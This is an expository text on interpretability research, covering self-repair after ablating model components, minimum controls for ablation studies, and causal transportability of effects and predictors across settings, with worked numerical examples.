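Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one. They say the parts that compensate for an ablated part are already active before the ablation, and that much of the apparent noise comes from the ablation method.

They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal that separated true from false. Ahmad and colleagues set this signal to different strengths λ, where 1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on the paired statement, and 0 is halfway between. Within that range, a later part's contribution to the right answer roughly followed a straight line:

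E(λ) = own + γλ.

Of 81 later neurons and similar units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of them, meaning that they counteracted the main signal, but less as the signal weakened.

This also explains how a part can look like a dormant backup. If own is 2 and γ is −2, the part contributes nothing in the intact model (λ = 1) and 2 when the signal is neutral (λ = 0). Comparing only those two conditions cannot show whether the part switched on or had been responding in proportion throughout, so the backups that Gong and colleagues call dormant could have been responding in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads from the IOI task, and seven followed a straight line with a negative slope. But most of their evidence comes from true-or-false answers, and they do not know whether the rule holds for longer text.

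Their scale also shows that zeroing a neuron can reverse or exaggerate its signal rather than remove it. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. The midpoint is 5, so setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives λ = −5, a "false" signal five times the normal strength. On the false statement it gives λ = 5, which exaggerates the signal that was already there. The distortion is even larger for pairs whose values are closer together, so the measured effect can vary from prompt to prompt for reasons unrelated to the neuron's importance.

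*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports another experiment, in which ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text were removed from Pythia-410M one after another. As they were removed, backup heads contributed more and suppression by other heads nearly disappeared. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups did not produce the same response, so the backups must also react to changes that reach them indirectly.

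### When a small drop means little

A drop can also be small because other parts were already doing the same work, the same redundancy that affects leave-one-out ablations. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), researchers disabled the five strongest induction heads in each of several models. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Without these five heads, the models lost between 3.6% (in GPT-2-large) and 63.7% of their ability to continue repeated text. Other heads were also involved. In Pythia-2.8B, disabling a connected group of 443 heads removed 97.1% of the ability, while disabling 443 of the remaining heads removed 2.9%.

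Removing the parts responsible for a behavior does not always reveal a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the parts that process whether a noun refers to something alive. The researchers removed the connections they had found and searched the rest of the network again. They found almost nothing in all four models. They note that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections. Repeating the search is still a useful check when someone claims to have found the parts responsible for a behavior.

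Self-repair is less of a problem if the aim is only to sort heads into important and unimportant ones. Rushing and Nanda argue that repair is usually incomplete and that a few heads matter far more than the others, so the main ones will still stand out. Heads near the dividing line may be misclassified. Single ablations are not enough to show that a head is unnecessary, or that one head matters twice as much as another.

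### A ladder of claims

Huang ranks claims about a part of a model in five steps, from correlation to mechanistic role. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearl's causal hierarchy, which has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. The table combines the two schemes.

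| Claim | Evidence needed | What it leaves open | Pearl's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation: the part's activity goes with the behavior | Recordings on many prompts | Something earlier may drive both | Association |
| Decodability: the activity predicts the behavior | A small classifier trained on the activity works on new prompts | The model may not use this information | Association |
| Intervention effect: changing the part changes the behavior | Ablation does more than on matched random parts, with new prompts | The damage may be general | Intervention |
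| Specific contribution: the part matters more for this behavior than for others | The same comparison on other tasks | How the part contributes | Intervention |
| Mechanistic role: the part performs a particular computation | Tests of what it responds to, and changes to its output with predicted results | Other mechanisms that would give the same results | Counterfactual |

Huang's five heads reach the third step in GPT-2 small.

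Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusals from the activations in one layer, refusal is decodable there, but an earlier layer may influence both those activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations makes the model refuse more often, they affect refusal on the prompts tested. They may not be the only mechanism, though, and the same change might not work against new *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around refusals. The third level concerns which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it had answered.

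Researchers can test a counterfactual claim about raw activations by running the same prompt again with one value changed, since, as McGrath and colleagues point out, they know every equation in a network and can intervene anywhere. Joshi and colleagues, who consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without specially controlled data, are too pessimistic about claims of this kind. Claims about concepts are harder to verify, such as a claim about what the model would have done if it had represented the request as harmful. Researchers would have to show which activations represent "harmful" and nothing else, and an ablation does not show that.

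### Assumptions that papers leave out

To get from an ablation to a claim about mechanism, a researcher needs *identification assumptions*, conditions under which the results determine the causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for experiments that replace activations:

- The parts studied include every route by which the model produces the behavior.
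- The replacement does not activate a parallel route that was dormant before.
- The score captures the behavior in question.

Backup heads can violate the first two, and accuracy near its floor or ceiling can violate the third.

Lin and Liu checked ten prominent papers on the inner workings of networks. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them, and none included a test that could have proved such an assumption wrong. Five treated a validation score, such as the size of an ablation effect, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and only one person rated them, so the counts do not show how common the problem is.

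They also had two people rate 30 papers, and again found no section on assumptions. This adds little to the detailed reading of ten papers, because the raters worked from titles, abstracts and basic details, and such a section would normally be in the main text. The raters also agreed poorly on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions.

Leaving out such details makes results hard to reconcile. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare.

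### Minimum controls

Most of the necessary checks are cheap on a small model. Huang's full analysis of GPT-2 small took 199 seconds on a computer without a graphics processor. A reader should look for at least these:

1. **A test of the intervention.** The code changes the chosen part's output, and nothing else, at the point where the researchers intervene.
2. **More than one replacement value.** If only zeros produce the effect, spoofing is a likely explanation.
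3. **A continuous score.** Log-probability or a difference between logits can show changes that accuracy misses.
4. **Separate prompts for choosing and testing.** Otherwise the chosen parts will look more important than they are.
5. **Matched random parts.** They should be equal in number and come from the same layers, with little overlap with the chosen parts. In Pythia-2.8B, half of the layer-matched control in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* consisted of heads from the group under test, and disabling it removed 90.5% of the ability.
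6. **Another task that the model can do**, if the paper claims that a part is specific to one behavior.
7. **Joint ablations or a repeated search**, if the paper claims that a part is unnecessary or that it has found all the parts involved.
8. **A stated claim and its assumptions**, with a test of at least one assumption and an account of what would change if it failed.

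## Writing down what differs between two settings and deciding whether an effect carries over

An ablation, however well controlled, measures an effect only in the setting where researchers ran it. To use the result elsewhere, they also need to know how the new setting differs and which differences matter for the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim turned this into a procedure with three steps:

1. Draw one causal graph that fits both settings.
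2. Add an extra node, S, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism may differ between them.
3. Work out whether the graph and the available data determine the effect in the target.

The procedure applies to the effects of a change. Whether a trained model's predictions stay accurate on new data is a separate question, because a predictor can also use associations that are not causal.

### Selection diagrams

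Suppose a team compares a new training method with the old one on a fixed set of training images. X is the method, Y is whether the resulting model classifies a test image correctly, and Z is whether that image is easy or hard. The graph is X → Y ← Z. A company wants to use the new model on its own photographs, a larger share of which are hard, so it adds S → Z to the graph.

A *selection diagram* records where the source and the target might differ. The two share one graph, but each has its own equations, v = f(direct causes, u), where u stands for background factors. The diagram contains every arrow of that graph, plus an arrow from a selection node to each variable V whose function f or distribution of u might differ in the target.

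Leaving out a selection node means assuming that a mechanism is the same in both settings. In the example, S has no arrow to Y, so the company is assuming that, for an image of given difficulty, each version of the model is as likely to be right on the company's photographs as on the team's. This rules out any effect of different cameras or labeling rules, except through difficulty. As in any causal graph, leaving out an arrow is the stronger assumption, so someone who is unsure should add it. But if S has an arrow to every variable, the source results are useless and the company can rely only on its own data. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that selection diagrams require more knowledge than a causal graph for one setting.

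The definition of when an effect carries over uses three kinds of information: P, the distribution of the variables in the source when nobody intervenes; I, the results of experiments in the source; and P*, the distribution in the target when nobody intervenes. The target effect P*(y | do(x)) is *transportable* if P, I and P* uniquely determine its value in every pair of source and target models that fits the selection diagram. If two such pairs have the same P, I and P* but different target effects, the effect is not transportable.

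### Reweighting

For the company's diagram, the effect follows in three lines:

P*(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

= sum over z of P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

= sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

The first line splits the target's images by difficulty, which is always allowed. The second relies on the training method not changing how hard the test images are. The third replaces the target's results at each difficulty level with the source's, which relies on there being no arrow from S to Y. Pearl and Bareinboim's general condition is that X and Z together block every path from S to Y after all arrows into X are deleted. They call such a Z *S-admissible*.

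Suppose the new method raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on easy images and from 60% to 70% on hard ones. In the team's test set, 80% of images are easy, so the method adds

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points.

Only 30% of the company's photographs are easy, so there it adds

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 points.

The company needs no labels for this calculation if it can tell easy photographs from hard ones, but the source must contain enough of each kind. If the team scored each version on a separate set of 1,000 images, only 200 in each set were hard, and the ten-point gain on those has a standard error of almost five points. The standard error of the overall gain is 1.5 points for the team's mix and 3.3 for the company's. If the company also has night photographs and the team had none, the formula can't be used to estimate the gain on them.

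The formula also assumes that the company uses the team's trained models. If it trains new ones on its own photographs, the share of hard images in the training data changes too. A model that has seen many hard images may gain less from the new method. If so, the training mix is another cause of Y that differs between the settings, and reweighting the test images does not correct for it. The team could check whether the training mix affects the gain by repeating its experiment with different mixes.

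### When the recorded variable is a proxy

According to *Flowers of the First Law of Causal Inference (3)* (2015), demographers in the 18th century already used reweighting to predict a population's mortality from death rates by age. But reweighting on a recorded variable just because its distribution differs between the two settings can make a correct estimate worse.

Suppose people labeled the images as easy or hard. The team's labelers were always right. At a second company, 80% of photographs are also truly easy, but stricter labelers call a quarter of those hard, so that only 60% carry the label "easy". The method adds 3.6 points at this company, just as it did for the team. Reweighting by the labels would instead predict

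0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 points.

The error comes from assuming that the gain on images labeled hard is ten points everywhere. At the second company, half of the images labeled hard are actually easy, so the average gain across all images with that label is six points.

In the selection diagram, true difficulty has arrows to both the label and Y, and S points only to the label. Since the label has no effect on Y, the team's overall result carries over unchanged. If S pointed to true difficulty instead, and the labelers at both places were always right, reweighting by the labels would be correct. Both cases could produce the same label distributions, so the company can tell them apart only by finding out how its labelers work. Pearl and Bareinboim's example of two cities has the same ambiguity with language skills and age.

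### When the variable lies between treatment and outcome

In the hospital example, the cleaning step (X) affects label quality, which in turn affects accuracy (Y). Suppose researchers randomly assign which of many hospitals use the step. Every hospital then trains a model, and the researchers record whether its training labels were good (mostly right) or poor.

| Average accuracy | Good labels | Poor labels |
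|---|---|---|
| With the step | 80% | 70% |
| Without the step | 82% | 72% |

For a given label quality, the step lowers accuracy by two points because it deletes images. But 90% of hospitals with the step end up with good labels, compared with 20% of those without it. Overall, the step raises average accuracy by five points, from 74% to 79%.

In a second group of hospitals, labels are better to begin with: 95% have good labels with the step and 90% without it. Accuracy would then be

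- with the step: 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 70 = 79.5%
- without the step: 0.90 × 82 + 0.10 × 72 = 81%.

Here the step lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. A single set of weights P*(z) would miss this, because the treatment changes z. The formula needs separate weights for hospitals with and without the step:

P*(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x).

It holds under three conditions. First, hospitals with the same label quality must reach the same accuracy in both groups, whether they all use the step or all omit it, so S has an arrow to label quality but none to accuracy. Second, label quality and accuracy must have no unmeasured common cause. If rich hospitals have both better labels and better scanners, label quality is a collider between S and wealth, and comparing hospitals with equal label quality creates an association between S and accuracy. Third, nothing in the target can influence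 both label quality and the choice to use the step. If the hospitals with the worst labels are the ones that adopt it, P*(z | x) understates how well the step removes errors.

An experiment in the target setting can replace the third condition. The second group of hospitals could run the step on samples of their images and have radiologists check the labels before and after. This would measure the step's effect on label quality without training a model. Pearl and Bareinboim mention such an experiment as a more expensive option in medicine, but in machine learning it may be the least expensive part of the work.

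### When the outcome mechanism may differ

If S points directly to Y, no reweighting can remove the difference. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves this for the smallest such diagram, in which X affects Y, an unmeasured variable affects both, and S points to Y. The proof constructs two models that produce the same available data but different effects in the target setting.

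Their example can be retold with teams that either use a method or don't, and then succeed or fail. Half of the teams have a hidden trait, and exactly those teams choose the method. In the source, a team succeeds only if an experiment makes it go against its usual choice. Under model 1 of the target, a team succeeds only if it follows its usual choice. Under model 2, every team succeeds.

| Success rate | Model 1 | Model 2 |
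|---|---|---|
| Source, teams choose | 0% | 0% |
| Source, method assigned at random | 50% | 50% |
| Target, teams choose | 100% | 100% |
| Target, every team made to use the method | 50% | 100% |

The first three rows are identical, and they contain everything a researcher could know without an experiment in the target. In the target's own data, no team without the trait uses the method. The source experiment includes such teams, but the arrow from S to Y means they may fare differently in the target. Other models can fit the same data while assuming different outcomes for teams that go against their usual choice, and across these models the method's effect on the target's success rate can be anything from −50 to +50 points.

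The exception is when no unmeasured variable affects both X and Y. The target's own users and non-users are then comparable, so P*(y | x) gives the answer without data from the source. But if the method is new and nobody in the target has tried it, there are no data for estimating P*(y | x), and the company has to run its own experiment or assume something more specific about how the mechanisms differ.

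An arrow from S to an earlier variable can also prevent transport. Suppose that the hospitals with the worst labels are the ones that adopt the cleaning step, and that how well the step removes errors may differ in the target. Then we cannot learn the step's effect on label quality in the target from either the target's records or the source's. The table summarizes the cases, assuming that the source experiment assigned the treatment at random and that S has no other arrows.

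| S points to | Effect in the target | Data needed from the target |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment | Same as in the source | None |
| A proxy that does not affect the outcome | Same as in the source | None |
| An effect modifier that the treatment does not change | Source effects, reweighted | How common each value is |
| A variable between treatment and outcome | Source results, with separate weights for treated and untreated | How common each value is with and without the treatment |
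| The outcome | Unknown from source data | An experiment, or unconfounded records of treated and untreated cases |

The first row holds because random assignment removes the influence of whatever normally determines who gets the treatment, so it doesn't matter if teams in the target setting are keener on the new method.

### A test for any diagram

Intuition is a poor guide for larger diagrams with several selection nodes and hidden variables. The general test uses the *do-calculus*, Pearl's three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Each rule applies only if the graph meets a certain condition. The first lets a researcher drop an observation that adds no information about the outcome. The second lets a researcher replace an intervention with an observation when nothing confounds the intervened variable and the outcome. The third lets a researcher drop an intervention that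 has no effect on the outcome.

The researcher writes the target effect as P(y | do(x), s*), where s* indicates the target setting, and applies the rules until no term contains both a do and an s*. The terms with a do can then be estimated from experiments in the source, and those with an s* from observations of the target. The formula for label quality meets this condition because P(y | do(x), z) contains no s* and P(z | x, s*) contains no do.

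Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that automates the search. They prove that it is *complete*, meaning that it finds a formula whenever one exists. When it fails, it identifies the part of the diagram that makes the effect impossible to compute. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019) explain in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* that after a failure, no other method will find an answer unless the researcher strengthens the assumptions. The formula also shows which variables to measure. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's larger diagrams, two of the variables do not need to be measured.

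Completeness assumes that the diagram is correct and that the distributions are known exactly, not estimated from samples. It also covers only what follows from the arrows. The arrows show which variables affect the outcome but not how they combine, and knowing how they combine can make an effect transportable when the arrows alone do not.

### Russian roulette and the choice of scale

The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt illustrated this with Russian roulette, in which a player loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at their own head. *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* (Cinelli and Pearl, 2020) uses a version with two cities. In an imaginary trial in Los Angeles, 1% of people die if they do not play and 17.5% die if they play one round. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die over the same period. The problem is to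 predict how many people in New York would die if everyone there had to play one round.

Other causes of death differ between the cities, so the diagram needs an arrow from S to Y, and the effect is not transportable. Yet the answer seems obvious. Five percent would die anyway, and the game would kill a sixth of the rest:

0.05 + 0.95 × 1/6 = 20.8%.

The table shows the game's effect on different scales, and what you would predict for New York if you assumed that the Los Angeles figure carries over.

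| Scale | Los Angeles | New York | Predicted deaths in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in death rates | 16.5 points | 15.8 points | 21.5% |
| Ratio of death rates (risk ratio) | 17.5 | 4.2 | 87.5% |
| Ratio of the odds of dying | 21 | 5 | 52.5% |
| Ratio of survival rates | 5/6 | 5/6 | 20.8% |

Only the survival ratio is the same in both cities, because it equals the share of empty chambers in the revolver. A researcher who reported the risk ratio would conclude that the effect depends strongly on the city, although the gun works the same way in both.

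Cinelli and Pearl derive this result from a more detailed diagram. They split the causes of death into bad luck in the game, B, and poor health, H. S points only to H. They add an equation in which a person dies if H occurs, or if the person plays and B occurs. They also assume that B and H are independent. Under these assumptions, the game kills the same share in both cities of the people who would otherwise have survived.

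The equation also relies on the assumption that the game never saves anyone. Suppose instead that it kills some share of those who would otherwise live and saves some share of those who would otherwise die, and that both shares are the same in each city. The Los Angeles trial then narrows the New York death rate only to between 16.8% and 20.8%. A second trial can determine both shares. If 10% of non-players and 25% of players die in Chicago, the only shares that fit both trials are one sixth killed and none saved. If 5% of non-players had died there instead, the two trials would imply that the game saves −103% of those who would otherwise die. That is impossible, so at least one of the shares would have to differ between the cities.

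For other mechanisms, other scales work better. In *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) discuss data on blood pressure drugs that multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in two groups of patients. Without treatment, the risk was 1.5% in one group and 20% in the other, so the drugs lowered it by about 0.6 percentage points in the first and 8 in the second. For yes-or-no outcomes in a roulette-like model, Colnet and colleagues recommend the risk ratio when a treatment prevents the outcome and the survival ratio when it causes the outcome.

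### Gains in points, error ratios and compute multiples

Machine-learning papers report effects on several scales, and readers often assume, without saying so, that the number on one scale carries over to their own setting. Suppose a method raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, and a reader's current model is right 95% of the time. A gain of ten points would give 105%, which is impossible. If the method instead halves the error rate, the model's accuracy would rise to 97.5%. The original result fits both descriptions, and which one carries over, if either does, depends on how the method works.

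Three simple mechanisms lead to different scales:

- **A checker that corrects a quarter of wrong answers and leaves right ones alone.** Errors fall from 20% to 15% in one setting and from 4% to 3% in another. The error ratio is 0.75 in both, but the gain is five points in the first and one in the second.
- **A compression step that spoils 5% of right answers and never repairs a wrong one.** This works like Russian roulette. Accuracy falls from 98% to 93.1% in one setting and from 80% to 76% in another. Errors more than triple in the first and grow by a fifth in the second, but 95% of right answers survive in both.
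- **A training method that works like doubling the computation.** The compute multiple is 2 in every setting, but the gain depends on what doubling the computation achieves there. If it would cut errors from 20% to 17% in one setting and from 20% to 19.5% in another, the method adds three points in the first and half a point in the second.

Even a compute multiple can change with the size of the training run. If a new method lowers the loss that remains after unlimited training, it eventually reaches losses that the old method cannot match with any amount of computation, so the multiple grows without limit. A constant multiple is plausible for methods that avoid wasted training, but not for methods that lower this remaining loss.

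The choice of scale also changes which assumptions a researcher needs. The reweighting formula assumes that, for each kind of image, outcomes with and without the method are the same in both settings. This fails if the company's cameras are worse and the old method gets only 50% of hard photographs right, compared with 60% in the team's data. A weaker assumption is that only the effect is the same. Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures*, show how to use this assumption for ratios and odds as well as differences, provided there are data from the target setting on outcomes without the method. A company can usually get these data by testing its current model.

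The weaker assumption still requires a choice of scale. On hard images, the method cut the team's errors from 40% to 30%. The company's accuracy on hard photographs, now 50%, will rise to 60% if the 10-point gain carries over, or to 62.5% if the one-quarter reduction in errors does. A reader who does not know the mechanism can calculate the result on each plausible scale. Here the two predictions are close and would probably lead to the same decision. When they would not, the company needs to find out how the method works or run a trial.

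### Partial pooling as an alternative

The statistician Andrew Gelman prefers to use a *hierarchical model* for such problems, in which each setting has its own true effect and these effects vary around a common average. The estimate for a new setting then combines data from that setting with results from the others, an approach statisticians call *partial pooling*.

Suppose that in many earlier settings a method's true gain averaged 4 points, with a standard deviation of 2 between settings. A company runs a small trial and measures a gain of 10 points with a standard error of 4. Each figure gets a weight of one over its squared uncertainty, so the estimate is

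(10/4² + 4/2²) / (1/4² + 1/2²) = 5.2 points,

with a standard deviation of about 1.8. If gains had varied more between settings, the company's own trial would count for more.

In an exchange with Bareinboim, Gelman argued that results from one population always give some information about a related one, so a verdict of "transportable" or "not transportable" is too crude. He preferred to ask what information distinguishes the cases and how much effects vary between groups. This is an advantage when many selection nodes are plausible, because the diagram then gives no answer, while a hierarchical model still gives an estimate with a wide margin of error.

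Pooling is weak because it treats the new setting as another draw from the same population as the old ones. Suppose all the earlier test sets had about 80% easy images. The gains would cluster tightly around 3.6 points, and the model would predict about 3.6, with little uncertainty, for a company where the true gain is 7.6. Pearl complains that standard ways of combining studies amount to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". Asking what distinguishes the cases, as Gelman does, could reveal the problem, but only if someone thinks of image difficulty. Drawing a selection diagram is a way to prompt that thought.

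Bareinboim's other objection was that when data do not determine an effect, more data narrow the estimate only up to a point, and beyond that the estimate depends on the assumptions built into the statistical model. Cinelli and Pearl show this in a simulation of the roulette trial. Without the assumption that the game never saves anyone, their estimate for New York still ranged from 16.8% to 20.8% with samples of 10,000. This is a reason to report the range, whichever method is used.

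The two approaches work well together. A team can use the diagram to decide which quantity should be stable, such as the gain on hard images, then pool estimates of it from earlier settings and reweight them for the target. Gelman also said he finds real applications more convincing than toy examples, and most examples in this dispute are toy ones.

### Unmeasured causes of the outcome

Huitfeldt objects that outcomes have too many causes for anyone to measure them all. If even one unmeasured cause differs between the settings, S needs an arrow to Y, and the procedure usually gives no answer. In his example, homeopathy has no effect on heart disease in a trial of men. Because the causes of heart disease differ between men and women and nobody has measured them all, one cannot conclude from the standard diagram that homeopathy has no effect in women either. Huitfeldt would look for a scale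 on which the effect is stable and adjust only for variables that change the effect on that scale.

The objection is especially serious in machine learning, where accuracy depends on many details of data, code and hardware. For most pairs of settings, a correct diagram with only a treatment and an outcome will have an arrow from S to the outcome.

Cinelli and Pearl reply that such a diagram should not yield an answer, because it contains no information about how the causes combine. Once the researcher adds that knowledge, the stable survival ratio follows from the model. The model also shows when the ratio stops being stable, which an assumed scale does not. They apply the roulette model to trials of vitamin A for children, using survival rather than death as the outcome. From a trial in Aceh, Indonesia, they predicted that 96.7% of treated children in West Java would survive, and 96.8% did.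 But if some children die of causes that vitamin A cannot affect, the model no longer implies a stable survival ratio, even if those causes are equally common in both places.

Researchers can often carry over an effect without measuring every cause of the outcome, as Huitfeldt argues, but this takes a claim about mechanism, as Cinelli and Pearl argue. For the compression step, the claim is that it turns right answers wrong at the same rate in both settings. If it mostly affects answers the model was barely getting right, a setting with more such answers will lose more, and the survival ratio will change. An average effect of zero doesn't automatically carry over either. The cleaning step that gains 10 points with poor labels and loses 2 with good ones would have an average effect of zero where one site in six has poor labels, but would gain four points on average where half do.

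### A graph that nobody can check

A skeptic may also object that a selection diagram only records the opinion of whoever drew it. Pearl and Bareinboim answer that any causal conclusion from observational data needs similar judgments about omitted factors, and that hidden variables and uncertainty about the causal graph cause the same problems for researchers who draw no diagram. The diagram at least lets colleagues see and dispute its assumptions.

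That is a good reason to draw the diagram, but it does not show that any particular diagram is right. Some of a diagram's assumptions can be tested. If S has no arrow to Y, the gain on hard images should be the same, apart from chance, in any two settings where someone has run the experiment. The impossible result for Chicago is another such test. Others cannot be tested with the recorded data, such as whether a company has stricter labelers or harder images.

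For a claim that they cannot test, researchers can calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the company will adopt the new training method only if it adds at least 4 points. With 30% easy images and a gain of 2 points on those, the gain on hard images must be at least

(4 − 0.3 × 2) / 0.7 = 4.9 points.

The team measured a gain of 10 points on hard images. The company can therefore be wrong about the missing arrow from S to Y and still make the right choice, as long as at least half of that gain carries over. If it needed a gain of 7 points, a drop from 10 to 9 on hard images would make adoption a mistake, and a small trial on its own photographs would be worth running.

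## Deciding which predictors survive a change of data

A selection diagram can show that the effect of a training method carries over to new data, but a trained model may still be less accurate on that data. A model predicts from P(y | x), the probability of label y among cases with features x. That probability can change even if every causal effect of interest stays the same.

Hospital staff often X-ray very sick patients in bed with a portable scanner, and these patients are more likely to have pneumonia. If the images show which scanner took them, a model can use the scanner type to predict pneumonia, although scanners do not cause pneumonia. At a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone, the scanner type no longer indicates how sick a patient is, and the model will diagnose pneumonia too often.

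### Three relationships between features and labels

When radiologists label X-rays by looking at them, the features cause the label. If a new hospital has different patients but its radiologists read images in the same way, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. The model's error at the new hospital is then, as Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) write in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*,

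R*(h) = sum over x and y of L(y, h(x)) P(y | x) P*(x),

where h(x) is the model's prediction, L is the loss and the star marks the target. Suppose a model misreads 5% of adults' images and 20% of children's. Its error is 6.5% at a hospital where 90% of patients are adults, and 17% at a clinic where 80% are children. The developer can calculate the second figure without labels from the clinic, by giving each source image the weight P*(x)/P(x). As with training effects, this works only for kinds of images that the source contains.

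If the label comes from a laboratory test for the infection, the label causes the features, because the infection produces the shadows in the image. When the disease looks the same everywhere but is rarer in the target, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not, which is called *label shift*. Suppose a shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. If half of all patients have pneumonia, the probability that a patient with the shadow has pneumonia is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) = 89%. If only 10% of patients have pneumonia, that probability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) = 47%.

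The valid correction here is to multiply the model's odds by the ratio of the target's overall disease odds to the source's. The overall odds fell from 1:1 to 1:9, so the model's odds of 8:1 become 8:9. The developer can estimate how common the disease is in the target without labels. If 17% of the target's images show the shadow, then the disease's prevalence p satisfies 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.17, so p is 10%.

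In the scanner example, a hidden variable, severity of illness, causes both a feature (the scanner used) and the label (pneumonia). Suppose 90% of severely ill patients get the portable scanner and 60% have pneumonia, while among other patients both figures are 10%. Within each group, the type of scanner is unrelated to whether a patient has pneumonia.

| | Half of patients severely ill | 10% severely ill |
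|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia among patients with a portable scan | 55% | 35% |
| Portable scans among patients with pneumonia | 79% | 42% |

Both P(y | x) and P(x | y) change, so neither correction is valid. Only the probabilities within each severity group stay fixed. If the source data include severity and the developer knows how common severe illness is in the target, weighting the source patients by severity gives the right answer. Otherwise, the developer can stop the model from using the scanner or calculate how large the error could be.

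The same images can be seen as causes or effects of their labels. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) note a disagreement about handwritten digits. The digit the writer had in mind caused the pixels, but the people who labeled the images looked at the pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues think the features cause the label in most datasets labeled by people, but may not when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. A developer must therefore find out how people produced the labels and whether they do it the same way in the target data. If radiologists at the new hospital use stricter criteria, P(y | x) changes even though the features cause the label.

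### Predicting from direct causes only

One general strategy is to predict the label, Y, only from its direct causes. Changing the equation of any other variable does not change Y's equation, so the relationship between Y and its direct causes stays the same. The relationship between Y and its effects can change whenever something alters how those effects arise.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with three equations:

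X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The best prediction of Y from its cause alone is X₁, whatever σ² is. The best prediction from both variables is (X₁ + σ²X₂) / (σ² + 1). If σ² is 10, this is 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂, and its mean squared error is 0.91, compared with 10 for X₁ alone. A model trained in the ordinary way would therefore rely mostly on X₂. If X₂ comes from a sensor that breaks and always reads one million, this model predicts values around 909,000, while the causal predictor's error is still 10.

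The guarantee concerns the largest error over all possible domains e:

R_worst(f) = max over e of R_e(f).

According to Arjovsky and colleagues, a predictor minimizes the worst-case error across environments if and only if it is the average of Y given its direct causes. The guarantee requires the model to observe all the direct causes. If one is hidden, its relationship with the observed causes can change, and the predictions will then be wrong. The mechanism that produces Y must also stay the same, except that its noise may vary within limits. All other changes must act on other variables.

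The guarantee also covers a very large set of domains, in which any variable other than the label can change arbitrarily. If some mechanisms cannot change, another predictor may be safer than the direct causes. Jalaldoust and colleagues construct a case with ten direct causes and a hidden factor that reverses the label 20% of the time. A feature W almost copies the hidden factor in the source domains but not in the target. In every domain, another feature, Z, copies the label 90% of the time and W the rest.

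| Prediction from | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Direct causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Z is a stable predictor even though it is an effect of the label. It can be wrong only when it copies W, which happens 10% of the time, so its error cannot exceed 10% however W changes. Even in that worst case, Z predicts the label better than the direct causes do. A developer who knows which mechanisms can change should use that knowledge instead of discarding every feature that is not a cause.

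### Colored digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested these ideas on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then reversed a quarter of the labels at random. A model that uses only the digit's shape can therefore predict the label correctly at most 75% of the time. They then colored each image red or green so that color matched the label in 80% of images in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. In the causal graph, shape affects the label and the label affects color.

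In both training sets, color is more reliable than shape, so the most accurate rule is to follow color whenever the two disagree. That rule is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test. A network with ordinary training had similar accuracies, 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. A network given grayscale images reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test.

Whether the causal feature, shape, predicts better than color depends on the size of the shift. A model that follows shape is right 75% of the time everywhere, while one that follows color is right as often as color matches the label. Color remains the better single feature until its agreement with the label falls below 75%. If agreement drops from 85% to 78%, a model that ignores color does three points worse than one that follows it.

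A developer who cares about average accuracy also has to consider how likely a reversal is. Suppose color will match the label 10% of the time with probability q, and 85% of the time otherwise. Predicting from color has an expected accuracy of 85 − 75q percent, which is higher than shape's 75% unless q exceeds about 13%. A developer who cannot tolerate a single collapse in accuracy would choose shape at a much lower q.

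### Searching for stable features

In the colored digits, the researchers knew which feature was stable. Two methods try to find such features from data by comparing several domains.

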